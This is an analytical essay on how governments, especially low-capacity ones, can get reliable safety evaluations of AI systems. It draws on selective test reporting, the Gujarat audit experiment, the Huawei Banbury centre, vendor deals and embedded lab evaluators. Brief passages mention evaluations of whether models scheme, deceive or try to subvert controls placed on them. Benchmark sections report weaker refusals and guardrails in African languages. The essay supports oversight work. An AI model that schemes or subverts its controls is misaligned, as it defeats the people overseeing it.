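An invented example shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. Suppose that before any testing the ministry puts the chance that the chatbot is safe at 0.6. A safe system passes a certain test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes it 10 percent of the time. A tester with no stake in the result runs the test once, and the chatbot passes. The chance that it is safe is now the chance that it is safe and passes, divided by the chance that it passes at all:

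0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61 = 0.93

Now let the vendor do the testing. It may run the test up to *n* times, each run independent of the others, and it stops when it gets a pass. It shows the ministry the pass and does not mention the failures. A safe system yields at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After seeing the pass, a ministry that knows what the vendor is doing should put the chance that the chatbot is safe at:

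0.6 × (1 − 0.05ⁿ) / [0.6 × (1 − 0.05ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

| Runs the vendor allows itself | Chance that an unsafe system yields a pass to show | Chance that the system is safe, given the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.63 |

As the number of runs grows, the chance that the system is safe falls back towards the ministry's starting estimate of 0.6, and the report becomes worthless, even though everything the vendor has told the ministry is true. An unsafe system needs ten runs on average to pass, which costs little if each run consists of a few thousand automated conversations.

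The ministry will rarely know how many runs the vendor allowed itself. Suppose it thinks the vendor is equally likely to have tested once or to have been ready to try up to ten times. A pass then raises the chance to 0.80. A vendor that tested only once gets the same 0.80, although the figure would be 0.93 if the ministry knew this. So the honest engineer's report is worth less because others in her position might have kept testing until they passed. She has as much reason as the ministry to want a way to prove how many tests she ran.

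A small amount of independent testing restores most of the value that a report loses to a conflict of interest. If a vendor that allowed itself ten runs reports a pass, and someone the ministry trusts then runs the test once and also gets a pass, the chance rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

The same arithmetic applies to a lenient pass mark. If the tester lowers the mark until safe systems pass 99 percent of the time and unsafe ones 30 percent, a single pass raises the ministry's estimate of the chance that the chatbot is safe only to 0.83, even if every result is published. The arithmetic also applies to the foreign institute, which has a rival product to protect and so a reason to report a fail. One honest fail would cut the chance that the chatbot is safe to 0.08. If the institute was ready to run the test ten times and report only a fail, that fail should lower the ministry's estimate only to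 0.38.

The example overstates the problem in two ways. Rerunning the same questions on the same chatbot would give much the same result each time, so a vendor gains less than the table suggests unless it varies the questions or the settings. A vendor may also repair the chatbot between runs, which is what testing is for, and its eventual pass then deserves more credit. But the ministry cannot tell whether a pass came from repairs or luck without seeing the failed runs.

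### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues measured how a conflict of interest affected audit reports, and what happened when they removed most of it. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the regulator.

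The rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

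The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. By lottery, 240 plants stayed under the old rules and 233 came under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings.
- Staff of engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, came back unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
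- In the second year pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits, or back-checks, to plants under the old rules to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings were within the limit, and the share reported by auditors was 29 percentage points higher.

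A cluster of reported readings just under the limit can have causes other than false reporting. Factories might clean up only as much as the law requires, or a captured regulator might have set the limit where the factories already were. In either case the true readings would cluster there too, and they didn't. Carelessness would have scattered the auditors' mistakes on both sides of the limit. The back-checks even found more very clean plants than the auditors did. The auditors were making up numbers unlikely to draw scrutiny, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass is cheaper than measuring and documenting an excellent one.

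Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance about 18 points less often at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. This fits Thompson's view that a conflict lies in the circumstances. Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors still placed 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14 percent.

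Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The drop was mainly in waste water, and air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the limits didn't rise much either, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit but issued closure warnings or had the power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

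The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine. They tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show the effect of each rule. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. After more than two years, the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

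A health ministry could copy much of this. If it assigned the laboratories and paid them from a common fund, they would have less reason to please the vendor. The back-checks would be harder without a legal limit to measure against, but doctors at a national medical school could repeat a random fifth of the test conversations and mark the answers themselves, which takes far less skill than designing the tests. The ministry would also need a penalty that the vendor feared as the factories feared losing their electricity, such as the power to withhold payment.

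### Getting the truth from interested parties

The Gujarat reform changed what auditors stood to gain. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when a decision-maker can get the truth without changing anyone's interests. They assume that information is verifiable, so informants can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. One informant may be enough if the decision-maker is sceptical and well informed. If not, rival informants can sometimes make up for it.

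A sceptic treats a vendor's silence as bad news. Suppose five vendors offer health chatbots that catch 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent of emergencies. Each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it, while the ministry knows the five figures but not which belongs to whom. If every vendor kept quiet, the ministry would expect the average, 85 percent, from each, so the vendors at 95 and 90 would do better to publish. The average among the silent vendors would then fall to 80 percent, so the vendor at 85 would publish. The vendor at 80 would follow, because the ministry would otherwise assume 77.5. Only the worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, but the ministry can identify it by elimination, and so learns every vendor's figure without running a test.

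For this to work, the evidence has to be genuine, and the ministry must be able to tell. In Gujarat the evidence was not genuine, and only the back-checks showed this. The ministry must also know what evidence to expect. A ministry that has never thought about regional accents won't notice that the vendor's report omits them, so it can't draw any conclusion from the omission. Milgrom and Roberts require the decision-maker to be well informed about both the facts that matter and what the informant wants. A low-capacity state can usually guess what a vendor wants, but it is much less likely to know which facts matter.

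The ministry must also know that the vendor has the evidence. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) show in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* that full truth-telling breaks down in their model as soon as the reader is unsure what the informant knows. In the invented test, if the ministry knows that the vendor ran the test exactly once and has no pass to show, it should put the chance that the chatbot is safe at 0.08. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the vendor tested at all, it should put that chance at 0.45 when the vendor is silent. A vendor with a failed test therefore does far better to say nothing and let the ministry suppose that it never tested. Governments that buy AI systems are often in this position because they have no list of the tests a company has run. Asking for a complete list in writing would help, because hiding a test would then require lying rather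 than just staying silent.

A ministry's scepticism also has to affect its contract decisions, because a vendor that expects to get the contract anyway has no reason to worry about the ministry drawing unfavourable conclusions, however sound its reasoning.

Milgrom and Roberts find that rival informants can reduce or remove the need for all this knowledge if their interests are sufficiently opposed. The exact condition, according to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that whatever the truth is, some informant must want it known. The foreign institute is useful here because its country exports a competing chatbot, so it will look for failures that the vendor's engineer would rather not find. If the ministry knows that the institute ran the test once and has no failure to report, the result is worth as much as an honest pass and takes the ministry to 0.93. Milgrom and Roberts also find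 that in many other settings a decision-maker needs both rivalry and scepticism.

Rivals need access to the evidence, because a competitor that can only use the chatbot as an ordinary caller will find far fewer faults than its maker knows about. Rivals may also want to hide the same things. If two competing chatbots both misunderstand callers who speak a minority language, neither company gains by proving it, since the proof would also damage its own product. Similarly, neither company will show that a telephone line staffed by nurses would serve patients better than any chatbot. The nurses' union would want that known but would need the companies' test results to prove it.

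## Assessments supplied by the company that sells the system

A vendor can usually find its product's faults more easily than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose by publishing them. Britain spent more than a decade trying to work around this problem with telephone equipment. The vendor paid for the testing and employed the testers, while the government's own experts controlled most other parts of the process.

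### The Huawei centre in Banbury

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, began buying network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in the mid-2000s, and officials did not tell ministers. As Huawei won contracts with other British operators, the government and Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its engineers searched Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Huawei employed the engineers and, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013), paid for everything.

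Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the centre in 2013 and was dismayed to find that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did not run it, as members had assumed. The committee called it a "self-policing arrangement" that was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) includes this criticism and the promise of a review.

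Kim Darroch, the UK's National Security Adviser, reviewed the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and left its staff on Huawei's payroll. He conceded in his report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), that this appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders. Taxpayers might also have become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ had put itself between Huawei and its customers.

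Instead, Darroch recommended tighter control over the centre, and from 2014 it worked like this:

- **Staff.** The government vetted every employee to the level it requires of intelligence officers, and removed those who failed. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers.
- **Choice of products.** The phone companies, the centre and the government's cyber security agency, the NCSC (part of GCHQ), set priorities together. The NCSC's technical director signed off the final programme.
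- **Oversight.** A board met several times a year, with the head of the NCSC as chairman and a Huawei executive as deputy. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final decision if members disagreed.
- **Audit.** The government paid for a yearly check, by the accountants Ernst & Young, of whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.
- **Reporting.** The centre sent its results straight to the phone companies. The board reported to the National Security Adviser every year, and the public could read the report.

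The terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) are as relevant to the committee's concerns as the findings. Four of the listed members came from Huawei or the centre itself, so the company had plenty of opportunity to argue its case, but it could not outvote the other members because the board did not vote.

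### What the centre found

The 2018 findings were mostly about whether the centre had been examining the right material. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code for the products it was testing. Huawei sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before.

Even complete source code proves little unless it is the code that runs in the network. To check this, engineers build the program from the source themselves and compare the result with the version the phone companies have installed. Huawei's own development teams could not do this reliably. After much work on four trial products, they and the centre managed it for one, and no phone company had installed that version. The board also learned that the makers of some critical components would stop supporting them in 2020, although Huawei meant the products containing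 them to last longer. It concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* reports that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. The NCSC wrote of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

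The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's promised improvements had worked. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. The newer one had only six full copies but still contained code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a command with "safe" in its name to call the unsafe version. The board thought some developers might be trying to hide bad practice instead of fixing it.

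### Why Huawei's own centre could publish this

The centre had most of the features that reduced false reporting in Gujarat. Huawei funded it but could not choose a more lenient tester, and the funding did not depend on the findings. The engineers needed British security clearance to keep their jobs, so they would have put those jobs at risk by favouring Huawei over the government. Most importantly, the board published the annual report, and a British official had the final say on it. Huawei could ask the board to leave out commercially sensitive matters, but the board only had to consider the request.

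The government could also check the work. In 2018 NCSC engineers went to Huawei's offices in Shanghai, chose OpenSSL themselves and had Huawei's staff search the live development database for it. The search showed an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some with known flaws. The government's involvement mattered because when the centre described many of the same defects in 2016, Huawei rejected its conclusions. The company accepted the criticism only after the NCSC and the board had taken it up.

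The reports came from people who had designed the arrangement and whose reputations were tied to it. The NCSC described the discovery of the defects as a sign that the model was working properly, which is plausible but also served the NCSC's interests. Ernst & Young found no serious threat to the centre's independence in either year, but the terms of the audit excluded the quality of the testing and whether the whole model was suitable. Still, the reports disclosed several hundred vulnerabilities and offered only limited assurance, which suggests that the authorities were not trying to make their scheme look good.

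Publishing the defects did not get them fixed. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on its engineering, but when the board asked for a plan for a single product, the NCSC and the phone companies judged the result unacceptable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports sustained progress on particular faults, but no overall improvement that met the standard the NCSC expected. It also reports that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's choice of what the centre tested. The board had to repeat that no contract should do this.

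### What a low-capacity state could copy

The health ministry from the earlier example could copy much of the paperwork. Its contract with the chatbot's vendor could let the ministry choose the test cases, publish the results and veto the choice of lead tester, and could require testers to report to the ministry and the vendor at the same time. A national audit office could check whether the testers were independent of the vendor, since Ernst & Young's work mostly involved budgets, hiring and records.

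Expertise is harder to copy. Even in Britain, Darroch noted a shortage of people with the skills to fill posts at the centre, GCHQ and the ministries. The number of staff needed may still be manageable, though. The centre completed about one product evaluation per employee per year while doing a good deal of other work, and a small state may have only a handful of important AI systems. A ministry would need at least one or two people who could do what the NCSC did in Shanghai, choosing for themselves what to check and asking to see the evidence. They could come from a university or serve several neighbouring countries.

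The ministry would also have far less bargaining power than Britain had with Huawei. The Intelligence and Security Committee credited the British government with using Huawei's concern for its reputation to make it invest in the centre. Huawei wanted contracts in a rich market that other governments watched. A company that gives away its chatbot to a small country loses little if the ministry says no, and the ministry may be afraid to ask for too much.

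Other countries' governments could read the board's reports, and Huawei equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013. But the board's terms excluded products for use outside Britain. The NCSC also warned that Huawei's engineering varied so much between product groups that it could not assume its findings applied to other products. The reports therefore gave a telecoms regulator in Nairobi good reason for suspicion but did not assess Kenya's networks.

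### What a ministry gets from an AI company

Most of what the health ministry can learn from an AI developer is in the company's public documents. The leading developers issue safety reports on their models, and some let outsiders run tests before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of external testing to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how well the model worked alone over long periods, whether it schemed or deceived, how well it planned laboratory work in biology and how good it was at hacking. These tests cover serious dangers, but the ministry couldn't learn from them whether its chatbot recognises meningitis.

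A government can ask for more if it signs an agreement with the company. Several governments have signed one, and the published terms mostly cover what the company will supply.

Rwanda and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding in February 2026. Anthropic says it will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government developers get access to Claude and its coding tool, along with training and usage credits. The memorandum also covers a 2025 education agreement, which includes 2,000 Claude subscriptions for teachers, training for public servants and an AI learning companion in eight African countries.

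*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes much the same package and stresses national priorities and "strong country ownership". Neither announcement names anyone who will evaluate the systems or gives a standard they must meet. Both also omit the value of the gift, the rules for patients' data, and whether Rwanda may publish bad results. The memorandum may cover some of this, but neither announcement came with its text, so Rwandan citizens cannot tell.

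OpenAI's programme is larger, and the company is more explicit about the interests behind it. In May 2025 it offered governments help with data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a joint fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's infrastructure project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI coordinates the programme with the American government.

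In its security terms, OpenAI promises a risk evaluation under its own Preparedness Framework before each deployment of a new model, but it gives the host government no part in the evaluation. One stated reason for the evaluation is that some advanced models may present risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". This sounds at least partly like a judgment on whether the host country is a safe place for the model, whereas the host's regulator would mainly want to know whether the model could harm the country. OpenAI also says that nobody gets access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, so a regulator would need the company's permission to inspect a system even if it runs in a data centre in the regulator's own country.

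### Schools, and clinics in Nairobi

OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries in January. The first partners were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and a conference of Italian university rectors. They receive training and ChatGPT for education, and they take part in research on whether pupils learn more.

By May, OpenAI (2026) was reporting "concrete signals of positive impact". In Kazakhstan, nine in ten of the educators it surveyed found ChatGPT useful for work, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one per user per day. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators in an early survey reported higher productivity. In Jordan, over a million students had used the assistant. These figures measure use or satisfaction, and OpenAI gives no comparison group, so they are not evidence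 that children learned more.

Estonia should produce a better assessment. The University of Tartu and Stanford University are working with OpenAI to follow more than 20,000 students over time, and OpenAI has committed to sharing the findings publicly. This is valuable, but OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether the universities may publish without its consent, and the partnerships start from a measurement suite that OpenAI designed. Estonia also has a strong university and an active foundation running the project. Trinidad and Tobago, which has the same vendor, may find it harder to supply an equal partner.

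The most substantial vendor-supported evidence from a poorer country is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its co-authors included OpenAI staff. The tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made every decision.

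The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some handled by clinicians with the tool and some by clinicians without it. Physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The study estimated that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

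The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. When the clinics followed up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out an effect on health. To reliably detect a gap of half a percentage point, a simple trial would need answers from about 25,000 patients in each group, more than this study had in total.

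The graders worked from written notes, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. A tool that prompts a clinician to record a patient's temperature improves the notes even if the clinician would have measured it anyway. Penda's staff built the tool and OpenAI supplied the model, so both organisations had an interest in the result, and OpenAI has since joined the Gates Foundation in a programme for African clinics. Choosing visits at random and using outside graders protect against careless or wishful marking, but not against selective reporting, since a reader cannot know how many unsuccessful pilots went unreported.

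I would still give this study more weight than a vendor's exam scores, because it measured clinicians treating real patients. I would give much more weight to a trial that was designed and analysed by people outside both organisations and was large enough to count recoveries.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026 AI developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement closer to the one at Banbury. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's access to each company's most capable internal models. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their private information.

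Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Testers used to see the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Those risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by sending questions to the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that seeks embedded access, but the argument is good and applies equally to the ministry's chatbot.

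In October Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who were given company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions.

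METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an assessor's right to disclose redactions can matter. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

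This right helps distant readers a lot, because they know where the gaps are and can decide how far to trust METR about them. METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

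OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.

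Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge. A company that sets the terms of its own inspection can also weaken them if nobody else has the power to object.

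The American government has asked for a little more. In an accord signed in September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord also calls for the companies to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's audit system before the reform.

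### What a third country can claim

Rwanda, Kazakhstan and every other country outside the United States have no stated right to see any of these results that are not public. None of the commitments on the White House's list mentions publication or foreign governments. Under the embedded programmes, everyone except the evaluator and the company sees only the redacted version of the evidence.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
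|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Huawei staff, vetted by the British government | Board with a British official in charge | It may ask for omissions, and the board decides |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR | Non-public information, though METR may say so |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | The assessors | Confidential information, and it may ask for delay |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | No published rule | No published rule |
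| Education for Countries, Estonia | OpenAI and two universities | OpenAI promises to share findings | No published rule |
| Anthropic and Rwanda | Nobody named | No published rule | No published rule |

The lower half of the table covers the agreements that governments actually signed for their schools and clinics, and it has the fewest rules. This may be partly because announcements are a poor source of contract terms. It is also what one would expect when a vendor is giving something away, since few ministers want to respond to a gift by asking about redactions.

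A government with a direct agreement could ask to see the private version of Anthropic's risk report on the terms that WHO offers medicines regulators. Anthropic has already shown a private version to METR, so it has a way to share the report with outsiders. A group of countries could make this request more easily than one country alone. The report would cover only the model, so the ministry would need a separate clause giving it the chatbot's test results, complaints and logs of conversations with patients.

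### The companies' case

The companies argue that nobody else can do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues are wary of conflicts of interest, but they agree that the private sector has much of the necessary expertise and data, and they list cost-effectiveness among the advantages of letting companies develop evaluations. Some tests need close access to an unreleased model. Some of the information involved would also be useful to criminals, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for using trusted evaluators instead of publishing everything. Darroch reached a similar conclusion about Huawei, and the centre's results suggest that the decision was right.

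The argument from access is a strong reason to test on the company's premises and perhaps to let the company employ the testers, but companies sometimes use it to justify more than that. Britain accepted both arrangements while keeping control over which products the centre tested and what the public learned. Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that outsiders can work on a company's own servers, which protects its secrets. And the company has less of an advantage in skill when testers need to predict what patients in Kigali will say to a chatbot.

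Companies can also say that failures damage their reputations, and this does influence them somewhat. Concern for its reputation persuaded Huawei to invest in the centre, and public criticism preceded the promise of $2 billion. But Huawei had known since 2010 that British experts would inspect its code, and the defects were still there in 2019. Reputation is an even weaker check when failures are hard to see. If the chatbot tells a mother in a remote district to wait until morning and her child dies, the company's reputation will suffer only if somebody connects the death to the call. The company holds the record of that call, and the ministry may have no right to read it.

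## Whether a test made elsewhere holds in the country of use

A ministry can reach the wrong answer even when the vendor hands over every record and nobody is at fault. Suppose a foreign university with no stake in the contract tests the health chatbot on emergencies described in English, finds that it catches 95 percent of them, and publishes everything. In the ministry's country, 70 percent of callers speak Hausa and the rest speak English, and the chatbot catches only 75 percent of emergencies described in Hausa. It will miss 190 of every 1,000 emergencies, while the ministry would expect 50 based on the university's report.

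The university's report lacks local validity. A test result has local validity if it holds in the languages, institutions and conditions of a setting other than the one where the test was done. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evaluator's independence, the rigour of the test, and the test's fit with the place where people will use the system. A report can have any of these qualities without the others.

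| | Test matches local conditions | Test made under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester has no stake in the result** | The ministry can act on it | An honest answer to a different question, which needs a local test |
| **Tester has a stake in the result** | The right question, with a possibly slanted answer, which needs an independent rerun | Both faults, and an independent rerun abroad cures only the slant |

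The Penda Health study in Nairobi involved real local patients but had co-authors from OpenAI, so an outside rerun would address its main weakness. The university's test was independent but in English, so other independent laboratories could repeat it and all report 95 percent without showing whether the result holds in the country of use.

### What happens outside English

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety results change with language. They started from a standard set of 100 harmful English requests, had people translate and adapt them for African languages, and added 343 new requests by writers in Nigeria. They sorted the models' replies into refusals, harmful answers and replies that missed the point, usually because the model had not understood. The figures for African languages here are averages for Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and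 Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target replies, English | Off-target replies, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
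| Average of all models tested | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The average refusal rate fell from 78 percent to 63 percent, but harmful answers hardly rose, because nearly all the lost refusals were replaced by replies that missed the point. This is alarming for a health service, even though it looks reassuring in a test of harmful requests. A chatbot that cannot understand a request for a poison recipe may also fail to understand a mother describing her child's stiff neck.

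This is also a reason for caution about larger gaps other researchers have reported. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark, finds that refusals fall from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages. A refusal rate alone does not show how many of the remaining replies were dangerous and how many were confused. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same confusion across ten African languages.

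Azime and colleagues also tested guardrail models, separate programs that companies use to label messages safe or unsafe. Nearly half of them scored 53 percent or less on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. About half the test messages were harmless, so random guessing would score roughly 50 percent. The team then trained small guardrails on its own data, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, which suggests that good local data can make up for a lot of computing power.

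The gap also depends on which model the vendor uses. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no more harmful answers in African languages than in English, but the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many in African languages as in English. On directly translated requests, Haiku's rate of harmful answers was 2 percent in English and 58 percent in Yoruba. A phone service for millions of patients may well run on a cheap model, so the ministry should not accept a report on the developer's best one. Newer models generally do better than older ones from the same company, so these figures will soon be out of date.

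Test results can also depend on the setting of the requests, not only their language. Akinode and colleagues adapted the English requests to African settings, so that a request for help with cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. In English, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2 percent of the original requests, 11 percent of the adapted ones and 20 percent of those from the Nigerian writers. The last figure exaggerates the effect of the setting, because the team had dropped the Nigerian writers' requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The adapted requests were not filtered this way, but they contain more detail than the originals, so the comparison is not exact.

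Foreign laboratories often use another AI model to grade the tested model's replies, which adds another source of error. Akinode and colleagues found that one such grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on 80 percent of replies in Swahili but only 57 percent in Amharic.

Accuracy can also fail to carry over from one country to another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three Indian audits which found that commercial face and speech recognition performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. A system can also fail within the country that built it. The child-welfare system that Eticas audited in Latin America often scored children whose data had not been used to train it, and in practice it detected poverty.

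### The network's joint tests

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which the international network of safety institutes tried to measure the language gap. The institutes tested two models with publicly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. On average, native speakers judged 85 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 74 percent of the other's, and the rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of the rate in English.

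This is milder than the African results, perhaps because developers have plenty of training text for most of the ten languages. The only African language was Swahili, which models handled most consistently in Akinode and colleagues' tests, so the exercise is a poor guide to Igbo or Yoruba. Even in Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. The AI judge and the human markers disagreed on 19 percent of the Japanese replies and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* also notes that human experts found errors in the automated results.

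The Canadian team's work on Cantonese shows how a translated test can go wrong. The translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the team judged the replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

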